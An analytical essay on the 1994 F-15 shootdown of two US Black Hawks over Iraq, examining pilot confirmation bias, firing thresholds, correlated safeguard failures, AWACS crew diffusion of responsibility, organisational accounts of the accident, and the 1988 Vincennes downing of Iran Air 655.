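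Some writers judge the pilots more harshly. The National Interest cites *F-15 Eagle Engaged*, a book by Steve Davies and Doug Dildy, as arguing that the two men failed in a fighter pilot's basic duty to identify an enemy aircraft correctly by eye, and that the Air Force did not put the blame where it belonged.

Being unable to tell two types of helicopter apart does not by itself make a pilot confident in a wrong answer. A pilot who knows he cannot tell a Hind from a Black Hawk learns nothing about which one he is seeing by looking at it (his likelihood ratio is 1), so he should report helicopters of unknown type. The wingman's testimony is close to this. He saw high engines, sloping wings and camouflage but no markings, and said, "I did not identify them as hostile—I did not identify them as friendly." The lead pilot reported Hinds. Poor training explains why he did not correct his belief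 when he saw the helicopters, but something else must have made him so sure of it.

### Confirmation bias in searching and weighing

Confirmation bias can affect which evidence a person looks for and how much weight he gives it. The 1994 evidence differs between the two.

The main sign that the pilots were biased in their search for evidence is that each made only one fast pass and neither asked the Airborne Command Element whether friendly helicopters might be in the area. The question would have been easy to ask, and several people aboard the AWACS knew that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu heading east. A correct answer would have changed the lead pilot's expectation from something like the first pilot's odds in the example to the second pilot's.

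The lead pilot may also not have waited for the one opinion he did request. After reporting Hinds, he asked the wingman to confirm, but the officer who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced he was engaging before the wingman replied. GAO reports that the wingman had said the same on three occasions, beginning with the account he recorded in his cockpit that day. That makes it less likely that he invented the claim for his defence, though it plainly helped him. In later testimony, the lead pilot began to play down how much he had needed the confirmation.

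The repeated IFF interrogations are evidence against bias in the search. A reply could only have counted against the lead pilot's belief, because only a friendly aircraft should answer. He interrogated the helicopters again after arming his missiles, when a reply would have meant calling off the attack. Someone trying to protect a belief would have had little reason to do that. The checks were weak, however, because he kept repeating tests that had already failed. If a mountain or a faulty setting had caused the first silence, it could easily have caused the next one too, so each further silence added little evidence.

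Stress might also have narrowed the search. Greitzer and Andrews review research in which people under stress concentrated on their main task, missed peripheral information, considered fewer alternatives and fell back on what they had learned earliest. A pilot flying at 450 knots below the surrounding hilltops and worried about gunfire was in a stressful situation. But Greitzer and Andrews were proposing a research programme, and nobody measured the 1994 pilots' stress, so this is only a possible explanation.

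The way the lead pilot weighed the evidence makes a better case for bias. He attributed the momentary Mode IV reply to an anomaly in his equipment. He did have reasons to trust it less than a steady reply, since it vanished at once and further attempts produced nothing. In the example, a reply with a likelihood ratio of only 1:3 would reduce the first pilot's odds from 38:1 to about 13:1, or 93%. If he dismissed the reply altogether, he would stay at 97.4%.

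Dismissing the reply altogether is hard to justify, because a reply is much stronger evidence of a friend than silence is of an enemy. The lead pilot also seems to have doubted his equipment when it showed a friend but not when it showed nothing. That difference is better evidence of confirmation bias than the fact that he discounted the reply.

Even so, he called the reply an anomaly only after he knew whom he had killed and was under investigation. He may have reasoned that way in the cockpit, or he may have barely noticed the reply at the time and looked for an explanation later.

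### How sure a pilot should be before firing

A pilot's decision to shoot depends on more than what he believes about the aircraft. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human judgement, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how much evidence he requires before he acts. A fighter pilot's firing threshold is how strong the evidence that an aircraft is hostile must be before he shoots.

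The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If a pilot fires, the expected cost is the probability that the target is friendly multiplied by the cost of a wrongful kill. If he holds fire, it is the probability that the target is hostile multiplied by the cost of missing an enemy. Firing has the lower expected cost only when

odds of hostile to friendly > cost of a wrongful kill ÷ cost of a missed enemy.

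If a wrongful kill is 100 times as bad as a missed enemy, the pilot should fire only when the odds that the target is an enemy are above 100:1, or a little over 99%. At 38:1 he should hold fire. In 39 such encounters, he would on average meet 38 enemies and one friend. Firing every time would do 100 units of harm, from killing the one friend, and never firing would do 38, from missing the enemies.

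Under the same rule, the pilot who started at 19:1 needed a look with a likelihood ratio above 5.3 to justify firing, and the pilot who started at 1:9 needed one above 900. One more look as weak as the first would have taken the uninformed pilot only to 76:1. He would have needed two such looks, each independent of the others. A second pass at the same speed and angle would probably have repeated the errors of the first.

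A pilot can reasonably believe that a target is hostile and still be wrong to shoot at it. Whoever gave him the false expectation bears much of the responsibility for his belief, but the pilot is still responsible for firing when his evidence was too weak for the stakes.

The figure of 100 is invented, but there is evidence that letting an enemy helicopter go would have done little harm. The lead pilot testified that he did not feel threatened by the helicopters, and the wingman said that a Hind could do very little against an F-15. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone. According to the commander of the Black Hawk detachment, the commander of the Combined Task Force used to tell the people he flew with that there was never any need to shoot at a helicopter. Eflein finds this curious, because the Task Force commander had the authority to tighten the rules but did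 not.

The rules of engagement made the threshold for shooting seem lower. When investigators asked the lead pilot why he had not spent more time gathering information, he replied that once he "had no doubt that they were Hinds" he had met the rules, and the next step was to shoot. Eflein points out that such rules permit a pilot to fire but seldom require it. The lead pilot seems to have treated permission to fire as an instruction to fire. This would explain why he acted so quickly even if he was not especially eager for a kill, and it fits the Board's finding that some crews had an over-simplified idea of the rules.

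Commanders had set stricter rules for firing over Bosnia, where pilots had to give repeated warnings and get radio permission from a headquarters in Italy before firing at aircraft that broke the flight ban. Within days of the shootdown, the rules for northern Iraq required greater care with helicopters. Secretary of Defense William Perry explained that pilots had more time to consider what to do about a helicopter because it flies much more slowly than a jet.

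A wish to shoot could affect this calculation in two ways. It could make losing the chance of a kill feel worse. If the pilot felt that missing an enemy was a tenth as bad as a wrongful kill, his threshold would fall from 100:1 to 10:1, and he would fire at 38:1 without changing his beliefs. Or it could change what he saw, as Snook's "desire to see an enemy" suggests. If he gave a view a likelihood ratio of 20 when it deserved 2, his odds would rise from 38:1 to 380:1 and pass even the 100:1 threshold.

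A pilot with a low threshold for firing can shoot while admitting that he is unsure, whereas a pilot whose perception is distorted feels certain. The lead pilot said he had no doubt. The wingman said he had identified the helicopters as neither hostile nor friendly, and he fired anyway. If both told the truth, the lead pilot overestimated his evidence, and the wingman either required too little evidence or relied on the lead pilot's judgement instead of his own. But both had reasons to testify as they did. The lead pilot could defend his shot under the rules only if he had been certain, and the wingman denied having confirmed the identification.

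### An experiment on readiness to fire

People can shoot friends they are able to recognise. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), 13 university students fired a laser gun at a research assistant who repeatedly stepped into a doorway 5.8 metres away. The assistant wore a balaclava and a baseball cap, which faced backwards to mark an enemy and forwards to mark a friend. Each session had 180 appearances, each lasting about 1.5 seconds.

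Every student did one session in which 89% of the appearances were enemies, and one in which only 11% were.

| Measure | 89% enemies | 11% enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Friends shot, as a share of friends who appeared | 33% | 1% |
| Average time to fire at an enemy | 1.11 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Friends shot in a 180-trial session (calculated from the shares) | 6 or 7 of about 20 | 1 or 2 of about 160 |

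The students were clearly able to read the cap, since they almost never shot a friend when enemies were rare. When enemies were common, they fired faster and shot a third of the friends. Students who fired faster tended to make more errors (a correlation of −0.64). When they instead pulled the trigger in response to numbers on a computer screen, the error rate was 55% when the numbers that required a shot were common and 2% when they were rare.

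Wilson and colleagues explain the errors as a failure to stop a habitual movement, which makes the experiment a poor model of the 1994 error. The F-15 pilots had eight minutes between the first radar contact and the first missile, and they were not firing at a stream of enemies every four seconds. The experiment also had only 13 participants, all students with little firearms experience. It does show that changing how common enemies are can multiply wrongful shootings by about 30, even when the targets stay equally easy to tell apart. It does not test whether expectation makes people see an ambiguous shape as an enemy, an effect that Snook's account depends on.

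### Evidence of a wish to shoot

The evidence about motive comes mostly from GAO's interviews with officials of the operation. The most telling episode occurred around 7 April, when an Airborne Command Element officer overheard F-15 pilots preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. He had worked out that it was outside the zone, and he suspected that it was bait to draw the F-15s towards other fighters or ground-based missiles. He told the pilots to "knock off" the engagement. They ignored several of his calls, so he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base, and they went back to the patrol point.

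That evening several F-15 pilots, including the ones he had called off, asked him whether he was a "combat player" and whether officers in his position were too conservative. Officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots as a group were "very upset" and thought he had interfered with their job. But the air component's Director of Operations commended him.

GAO does not identify either pilot in the shootdown as having taken part in the episode. The episode is evidence about the mood among the F-15 pilots, and it suggests another reason why the lead pilot did not consult the Airborne Command Element, since everyone had just seen that this officer might say no. A pilot who wants to shoot and expects to be stopped has a motive not to ask, however sure he is of his target. The apparent confirmation bias in the search for evidence could therefore have been a way of avoiding an unwelcome order.

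The officials also described a rivalry between the F-15 and F-16 pilots that had become unusually intense. F-16s had made the only fighter shootdown of Operation Provide Comfort and all of those over Bosnia. On 14 April two F-16s were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The Combined Task Force's commander thought this was part of the reason for the pilots' haste, because involving the chain of command would have slowed them down and ruined their chance of a kill. The lead pilot fired about 10 minutes after the F-15s entered the zone, just as the F-16s became due. That timing is consistent with the commander's explanation, but also with an intercept flown without a pause by pilots who were not thinking about the F-16s.

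The commander had an interest in blaming the pilots' rivalry, because he had received a letter of admonition over the shootdown and lost his command, and this explanation drew attention away from his own staff's failures. The F-15 squadron's operations officer is more persuasive, because he came from the pilots' own unit. He said that they had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions. The Board's senior legal adviser thought their attitude "unnecessarily aggressive". The Mission Director calculated that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned to engage the helicopters before they could cross the 36th parallel. If he was right, the coalition would have lost nothing by waiting, but the two pilots could have lost their chance to engage if the F-16s arrived first.

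The dangers the lead pilot cited (ground fire, terrain and other aircraft) are good reasons for a short, fast pass, but not for shooting immediately afterwards. Once he had climbed away from the helicopters, he could have stayed high and talked to the Airborne Command Element.

The National Interest reports that the wingman ended the engagement with the words "Stick a fork in him — he's done!" The remark shows that he was elated after the kill. It is weak evidence of his motives beforehand, and a pilot who sincerely believed he had destroyed an enemy might say the same thing.

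No witness reported either pilot saying before the shootdown that he wanted a kill. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, but it would explain the pilots' haste, which their stated reasons do not.

### Hindsight and blame

A general objection to explaining the shootdown by confirmation bias is that anyone who ends up with a false belief must have given too little weight to some contrary evidence. A reader who knows that the helicopters were friendly can pick out that evidence afterwards and call the neglect of it a bias. If the helicopters had been Hinds, the one-second Mode IV reply really would have been an anomaly, the single pass would have looked efficient, and nobody would have criticised the pilots for discounting the reply.

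One way to meet the objection is to ask which criticisms would still hold if the helicopters had been Hinds. The criticism of how the lead pilot treated the Mode IV reply mostly would not, because it depends on knowing that the reply was probably genuine, and nobody has cited a rule for handling a reply that came and went. But he would still have failed to report the intercept to the Airborne Command Element, a written duty that the Director of Operations had stressed a week earlier. He would still have fired without establishing the helicopters' nationality, since he admitted they could have been Syrian or Iranian. The wingman would still have fired at something he had not identified.

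Other encounters show how pilots responded to an unexpected aircraft before anyone knew the outcome. The squadron had correctly identified the unlisted Russian aircraft. The lead pilot had once intercepted a United Nations helicopter over Bosnia and had not shot it down, though the rules there were stricter. An unexpected aircraft therefore did not inevitably lead these pilots to fire, but two cases are too few to show what made the difference on 14 April.

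In a later case, investigators assigned the blame differently. Greitzer and Andrews describe a 2003 incident near Nasiriyah, Iraq, in which a Marine captain called in two A-10 attack aircraft and gave the pilots blanket approval to attack, not realising that dozens of Marines were in the area. Through binoculars, the pilots could see white pickup trucks but not the Marines' green armoured vehicles. Ten Marines died, though Iraqi fire may have killed some or all of them. US Central Command blamed only the captain and cleared the pilots.

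The F-15 pilots had also acted on a false picture that others had given them. But no one had approved their attack, and they were supposed to report the intercept to an officer on the radio, who could have forbidden them to fire.

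## Why several checks failed together

In a letter quoted by GAO, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that the operation had had "a series of safeguards—some human, some procedural, some technical", and that these had clearly failed. The day after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* described four electronic signals by which the fighters or the AWACS could have recognised the helicopters. The safeguards also included the day's schedule, the AWACS controllers, the Airborne Command Element and visual identification by the two pilots. Independent checks would hardly ever have all failed at once, but several of these relied on each other or lacked the same piece of information.

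### What makes a check independent

Evidence is independent of a belief when its errors come from a different source than the belief's errors. Two observers of the same target are independent if one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong. Two good observers will usually agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that they depend on each other.

Suppose each of two observers errs with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the observers always err together. Then

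probability that both err = p² + r·p(1−p).

The p² term is the chance that two unrelated errors coincide, and the rest of the formula comes from whatever the observers share. One can think of r as the fraction of occasions on which the second observer repeats the first's answer. On those occasions both err with probability p, and on the others with probability p². The weighted average, r·p + (1−r)·p², is the same formula rearranged.

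The table uses an invented error rate of one in ten (p = 0.1) and assumes that observers mistake friends for enemies as often as enemies for friends.

| Correlation r | Both err | Second observer errs when the first has erred | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1 |

After his look, the uninformed pilot in the earlier example had odds of 38:1 for "hostile", but he needed more than 100:1 to justify firing. An independent colleague who agreed with him would have raised the odds to 342:1. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the colleague's agreement would have raised the odds only to about 66:1. A colleague who repeated his answer would have left them at 38:1.

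Adding observers does not solve the problem when they often copy one another. Suppose each observer is wrong 10% of the time, and that half the time everyone repeats one person's answer, while otherwise each judges separately. Two observers will then both be wrong 5.5% of the time, and five will all be wrong 5.0% of the time. If the five always judged independently, they would all be wrong only 0.001% of the time.

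Nobody measured p or r for the 1994 crews, but investigators traced where the checks got their information. The F-15 pilots' flow sheet and the tasking order amounted to one piece of evidence that the zone was empty, because staff had copied one from the other. The order gave no flying times for the helicopters because the air component's planners did not have them. Leveson and colleagues report that the Military Coordination Center's weekly helicopter schedules were too incomplete to plan with. Its daily reports had newer information but came too late for the next day's order, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air component. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

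### "Tally two"

The wingman's pass should have given the lead pilot a second opinion, but the wingman was likely to repeat any mistake the lead pilot had made. He had just heard the lead pilot report Hinds, and he had the same flow sheet and the same poor training in recognising helicopters. He also saw the helicopters from above, but from farther away and for less time. If their fuel tanks looked like a Hind's weapons to the lead pilot from that angle, they would probably look like weapons to the wingman too.

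The wingman says that he did not identify the helicopters and that "Tally two" meant only that he had seen two of them. The lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds. The inquiries disagreed about how to interpret the exchange.

The Accident Investigation Board concluded that the wingman's reply had reasonably led the lead pilot to believe that the wingman had independently seen two Iraqi Hinds. The commander of the pilots' wing, whom the Air Force appointed to conduct the preliminary disciplinary inquiry, reached the same conclusion and charged the wingman. According to GAO, however, the commander took no testimony himself and relied on the Board's interviews. His agreement therefore adds little support to the Board's conclusion.

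A military judge investigated the charges at a hearing in November 1994. The government called one witness, the lead pilot, who had immunity for his testimony. The judge focused on whether the lead pilot had announced the engagement before or after the wingman replied. He reasoned that if the announcement came first, the lead pilot had relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. He thought this order was more likely and recommended dismissing the charges.

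The Board and the judge were in effect describing different events, since the lead pilot cannot have relied on a reply he had not yet heard. The order matters much more for the wingman's guilt than for the value of the check. If the announcement came first, the lead pilot had already decided without a second opinion. If the reply came first, the wingman had told him how many helicopters he could see but not what type they were.

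The lead pilot did not question the vague answer. Leveson and colleagues point to a policy of minimising radio talk, which encouraged abbreviated phrases and made pilots reluctant to clear up misunderstandings. They also cite a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown. Piper writes that fighter training programmes now teach that these calls were perhaps the worst pilots have ever made during a combat intercept.

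Rank may have made it harder for either man to question the other. The lead pilot, a captain, was in charge of the flight. His wingman was a lieutenant colonel, an instructor and the commander of their squadron. A captain could easily take his commander's lack of objection as approval, and a wingman could feel bound to follow his flight leader. This is conjecture about the two men, but it would explain how each could rely on the other's judgement.

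The wording of the request also mattered, because the lead pilot named the type and asked for confirmation, so almost any brief, positive-sounding answer would seem to agree with him. If he had asked the wingman what type of helicopter he saw, the honest answer, according to the wingman's testimony, would have been that he did not know.

### Who knew what aboard the AWACS

The AWACS crew, unlike the wingman, had information that did not come from the lead pilot. The helicopter crews had spoken to them by radio, and the helicopters' IFF replies had appeared on the AWACS screens. According to the Board President's opinion, reprinted in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the Mission Crew Commander, the Senior Director, the en-route controller and the zone controller all had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the reported contacts. He found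 no evidence that any of them had been aware of this information, recognised it or responded to it.

The en-route controller had the best chance of connecting the contacts with the Black Hawks. When the helicopters left Zakhu, their crews told him they were bound for "Lima", the code word for Irbil. Leveson and colleagues report that he did not know which town this meant and did not look it up. He assumed the helicopters would stay near the border of the zone. After the shootdown he looked for the list of code words and found it in the surveillance section at the back of the aircraft.

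The en-route controller normally handed an aircraft over to the zone controller when it entered the zone. Controllers skipped this step for helicopters, which usually spent little time just inside the border, probably because two handovers on each trip seemed a waste of effort. As a result, the zone controller, who was directing the F-15s, was not following the helicopters, and the en-route controller, who was still responsible for them, did not know where they were.

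The surveillance officer noticed that something was wrong when the helicopter symbol drifted across the screen without a radar track attached. She placed an arrow on the Senior Director's screen to draw his attention to the symbol. He did not respond, and the computer removed the arrow after 60 seconds.

At his court-martial, the Senior Director said the crew had removed the helicopters' symbols partly because they believed the helicopters had landed. They also knew that a data link was sending the AWACS picture to commanders on the ground, and they did not want to send a false position. He called removing the symbols "the most accurate thing for us to do". But although the crew did not know the helicopters' position, they knew that two friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone, and deleting the symbols removed the reminder of this. A symbol marked as uncertain would have been more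 accurate than an empty screen.

The surveillance section and the controllers disagreed about who should identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance crew told investigators that their responsibility lay south of the 36th parallel, outside the no-fly zone. The controllers thought surveillance handled unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers. Each group could therefore see an unidentified contact in the zone and leave it to the other.

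It was the crew's first day working together. They had done one of the two simulator sessions that the Air Force required before deployment, and some members had missed it. The simulator's maps and rules of engagement were out of date, and its list of friendly participants left out the Black Hawks. The operation's leaders knew that training in the United States lagged behind practice in Turkey, so they put experienced instructors on each new crew's first flight. On 14 April one instructor was on a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

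### Why nobody spoke, and how silence sounded

The crew might have forgotten the helicopters because their symbols were missing, but that does not fully explain why nobody questioned the attack, since several people knew that two Black Hawks had flown east. Scott Snook attributes part of the crew's inaction to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a task to the others.

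A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a controller who knows that warning the pilots is his job does so 60% of the time when friendly helicopters are near. Four such controllers, acting independently, would all stay silent 2.6% of the time. If each instead expects one of the others to speak, and so warns the pilots only 10% of the time, all four would stay silent 66% of the time. A single controller who knows the job is his would stay silent 40% of the time.

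The same numbers determine how much the pilots could learn from hearing no warning. If controllers never give a warning when no friendly aircraft is present, silence from four controllers with clear duties is about 39 times as likely with a hostile target as with a friendly one. For four controllers who leave the job to each other, silence is only about 1.5 times as likely. The pilots would hear the same silence from either group. The Board President found that, in practice, AWACS crews did not routinely monitor the Black Hawks' flights or tell other aircraft about them. Silence about helicopters was therefore very weak evidence that none were there, but the F-15 pilots had no reason to know that.

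The pilots may also have taken the silence of the Airborne Command Element, an officer with the power to stop them, as approval. The Board's senior legal adviser told GAO that they had reason to believe the officer was listening to their conversation with the controller. The officer, meanwhile, expected them to state their intentions or ask for guidance. GAO reports no testimony from either pilot that he relied on the officer's silence, so this explanation is an inference from what both sides did.

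### Drift from the rules, or a system that could not correct itself

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook adds a theory of the whole organisation to his accounts of the pilots and the AWACS crew. He calls it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People adjust general rules to suit their own work, which saves effort and does no visible harm while groups seldom depend on each other. It becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly do depend on each other and each expects the others to be following the original rules.

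Several habits in the operation fit this description. Helicopter crews left their IFF on the Turkish code and stayed on the en-route frequency. Controllers did not hand helicopters over at the border. Fighter pilots may have stopped reporting intercepts to the Airborne Command Element. On most days these habits made no difference, but on 14 April the F-15 pilots trusted a written rule that fighters went in first, while the helicopter crews were using an exemption that the F-15 pilots had never heard of.

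Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, treats accidents as failures to control hazards. In her method, investigators first map who controls whom, from the top commanders down to the pilots. For each level, they then state a safety constraint, a condition that people at that level must maintain, and ask why those people failed to maintain it. At the lowest level, the constraint was that nobody should fire at friendly aircraft. Higher up, commanders had to make sure pilots and controllers had accurate schedules, compatible radios and consistent procedures.

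Every controller in this analysis, whether a pilot or a general, acts on a mental model of the situation and needs feedback to keep it accurate. The F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area, while the en-route controller thought the helicopters were near the border. The Airborne Command Element expected the pilots to consult him before they fired.

The commander of the Combined Task Force gathered information at first hand from two places, and both gave him a false idea of the operation as a whole. Leveson and colleagues explain that he often flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks and had the impression that the AWACS was monitoring them properly. He also flew F-16s. He saw the helicopters' schedules at F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron received them, but the head of that F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain them. The commander had no formal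 audit that might have corrected his view.

The two accounts overlap, because Leveson and colleagues also describe practice moving away from written procedure as people look for more efficient ways to work. They differ in three respects:

- **The rules.** Drift assumes a sound rule from which people depart. Leveson and colleagues point out that commanders had never written procedures for the AWACS to handle helicopters in the zone. The list of aircraft that F-15 pilots had to call on the ordinary radio setting also left out Black Hawks. Perfect obedience would not have closed these gaps.
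- **The missing handover.** According to Leveson and colleagues, Snook blames a failed computer terminal, which kept the en-route and zone controllers from sitting side by side. They reply that the en-route controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two men sat together. They concede that the controllers might have talked more informally in their usual seats, but doubt that this would have made the difference.
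- **The pilots' speed.** Snook attributes the quick attack partly to responses that fighter pilots learn so thoroughly that they become automatic. Leveson and colleagues consider this possible but think that nobody can settle the question, given how the pilots' explanations changed under investigation.

Leveson and colleagues make the stronger argument about the handover, because a fault on one day cannot explain a practice that was already normal. Their wider account also better explains why the planners' information never reached the F-15 pilots. After the operation's mission changed in September 1991, the task force lost the post responsible for communication between the Military Coordination Center and the air component, and nobody replaced it. Drift, however, better describes the crews' habits.

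Neither account fully explains why the accident happened on 14 April. Leveson and colleagues say the usual practice seemed safe until the helicopters stayed longer and flew deeper into the zone than normal. But GAO lists flights beyond Zakhu to Kurdish villages among the helicopters' ordinary missions, so such a flight cannot have been entirely new. The operation had run for three years with many of the same weaknesses, but apparently never with this combination of a deep helicopter flight, a new AWACS crew and two F-15 pilots ready to fire after one pass.

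In *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012) applied four methods of accident analysis, including Leveson's, to this shootdown. They rated the methods on eleven criteria and preferred Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork to Leveson's method. They were ranking tools for analysing accidents, so their result does not show whether Snook's or Leveson's explanation of the shootdown is better.

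### Do these accounts excuse the people involved?

One objection to organisational explanations is that they excuse individuals. If more than 130 mistakes contributed to the shootdown, each person can blame the mistakes of others. The Army's legal review of the task force's Chief of Staff, an Army colonel, comes close to excusing him in this way. The reviewer considered whether he was responsible for the breakdown in staff communication and recommended no action, partly because the colonel had arrived recently, knew little about air operations, and had relied on experienced colleagues under whom the deficiencies had occurred.

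Legal reasoning, as well as theories of organisations, could obscure responsibility. The officer who conducted the inquiry into the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide, calling the pilots' misidentification "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That may have been sound criminal law, but it describes the accident poorly. The crew were there partly to help pilots tell friends from enemies, so they should have foreseen that a pilot might misidentify an aircraft. The mistake also depended on the crew's conduct, since a warning from them would probably have prevented it.

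Leveson and colleagues reply to the objection by separating explanation from blame. They aim to find conditions that someone can change before the next accident, and identifying those conditions does not acquit anyone. How far the conditions excuse a person depends on what he knew and what he could reasonably have done. The helicopter crews had a good excuse for using the wrong IFF code, because nobody had told them the right one. The en-route controller had a weaker excuse for not knowing where "Lima" was, since the list of code names was aboard his aircraft. Organisational failures explain why nobody corrected the lead pilot, but he had little excuse for not calling the Airborne Command Element, since the call was his duty and would have taken seconds.

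Looking for someone to punish can also make the causes of an accident harder to find. In a safety investigation, the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely. In the accident investigation that replaced it in 1994, witnesses' testimony could be used against them. Leveson and colleagues say the threat of court-martial is one reason nobody can now establish how the AWACS crew had really divided its work. The families had a strong claim to a public account, but investigators probably learned less about the causes than they would have in a confidential investigation.

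### What changed afterwards

Commanders began making changes on 15 April, the day after the shootdown. Of the main changes GAO lists, some gave pilots new evidence and others gave them new instructions.

| Change | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Radios that let Black Hawk crews talk to fighters | Independent evidence | A helicopter crew can identify itself without IFF or the AWACS crew |
| Helicopter flight times in the Air Tasking Order | Independent evidence | Pilots learn from the Army's plans, before they look, that friendly helicopters may be there |
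| White stripes on the rotor blades | Independent evidence | Pilots can recognise a Black Hawk from above, whatever their displays show |
| Spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV before entering the zone | Procedure | Crews find faulty equipment or wrong codes early |
| Tighter rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters | Procedure | Pilots face more restrictions before they may fire |
| Clearer AWACS duties, and a colonel with no other job to command the air component | Procedure | Fewer people can assume that a task belongs to someone else |
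| Retraining and recertification of AWACS crews | Procedure | An existing check becomes more reliable |

The evidence in the first three rows is independent of the errors that misled the pilots in 1994, but it can also fail. The Army's plans could change during the day, which would mislead everyone relying on the published times. The stripes help only if a pilot comes close enough to see them and knows what they mean. Radio contact is the most robust of the three because it lets the pilot question the people he might be about to shoot, though he still has to work out whether the person answering is in the aircraft on his radar. According to Piper's book, as Leveson and colleagues report it, helicopter pilots had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They got the new radios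 only after the shootdown.

The procedural changes were useful too. A Mode IV test before entry would catch a wrongly loaded code, though a mountain could still block a later reply. Clearer duties would reduce the chance that each of four controllers left a warning to the others. Tighter rules would make it harder for a pilot to act on a weak identification.

Training reduces each observer's error rate, p, while a separate source of information reduces the correlation between their errors, r. In the earlier example, with an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both observers err at the same time in 5.5% of cases. Halving each observer's error rate lowers this to 2.6%, and removing the correlation instead lowers it to 1%. The figures are invented, and training could help more if the correlation were weaker, but the example shows why retraining could not replace the radios.

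The Air Force put a great deal into retraining after the shootdown. It recertified all AWACS crews by 13 October 1994 and had increased their number from 28 to 40 by August 1996. It also reduced crews' temporary duty from 166 days a year in January 1995 to 135 in July, with a target of 120.

Another change gave the operation's leaders better information about their own pilots. The task force commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but his superiors had said they could not spare one. After the shootdown they assigned one, which the air component's assistant director of operations told GAO had "paid big dividends". But an assessment team that visited in October 1995, a year and a half after the shootdown, made 166 further recommendations.

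## Later and earlier shootdowns in which machines took part

Good evidence prevents an error only if someone notices it, believes it and passes it on in time. In 1994 the helicopters' IFF replies appeared on the AWACS screens, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. Four other cases, from 1988 to 2026, help to show what happens when people with a mistaken belief receive a machine's output. Investigators have described two of the machines in detail: the Aegis system aboard a US cruiser and the Patriot missile system. Both followed rules that engineers had written, so they were forerunners of an AI identification cue, which is any output of a learned model that gives a pilot a target's identity or possible identity.

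### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, and records their data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the review comments of General George Crist, head of US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

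The recordings show an ordinary flight. The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai, climbed steadily along a civil airway and answered IFF interrogations with the Mode III code the control tower had assigned. Two missiles hit it about seven minutes after take-off, as it climbed through 13,500 feet.

The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to attack them. They had reason to fear this because the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas eight days earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. But Bandar Abbas also served airliners. Ten civil flights were due to leave that day, whereas F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the contact appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes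 late.

A misleading IFF signal then turned suspicion into an identification. The supervisor's separate IFF indicator briefly showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no Mode II equipment. The supervisor had set the indicator to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, and the setting stayed there as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were also carrying radio signals unusually far. Crist thought it plausible that a military aircraft on the ground had sent the reply.

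The reply appeared only once, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track. The tactical information coordinator, who reported on air contacts to the rest of the team, interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III. By then the supervisor had announced a possible F-14, and another operator had put that label on the ship's large screens. Crist wrote that from that moment the air-defence team was convinced the aircraft was an F-14.

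### A climbing aircraft and a report of descent

The captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. According to Crowe, the first of these reports came 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Other crew members also remembered low altitudes.

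| Crew member | What he recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft controller | 7,700 feet at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet |
| Radio operator, about to give a final warning | 7,800 feet, 450 knots | About 11,200 feet, 371 knots |
| Identification supervisor, during the engagement | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots | 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots |

The coordinator's own display would have shown the altitude rising. Crist adopted an expert report's explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure what is happening may perceive what fits that belief because "the mind may reject incongruent data". This goes further than weighing evidence with bias, because the observer misperceives the evidence itself.

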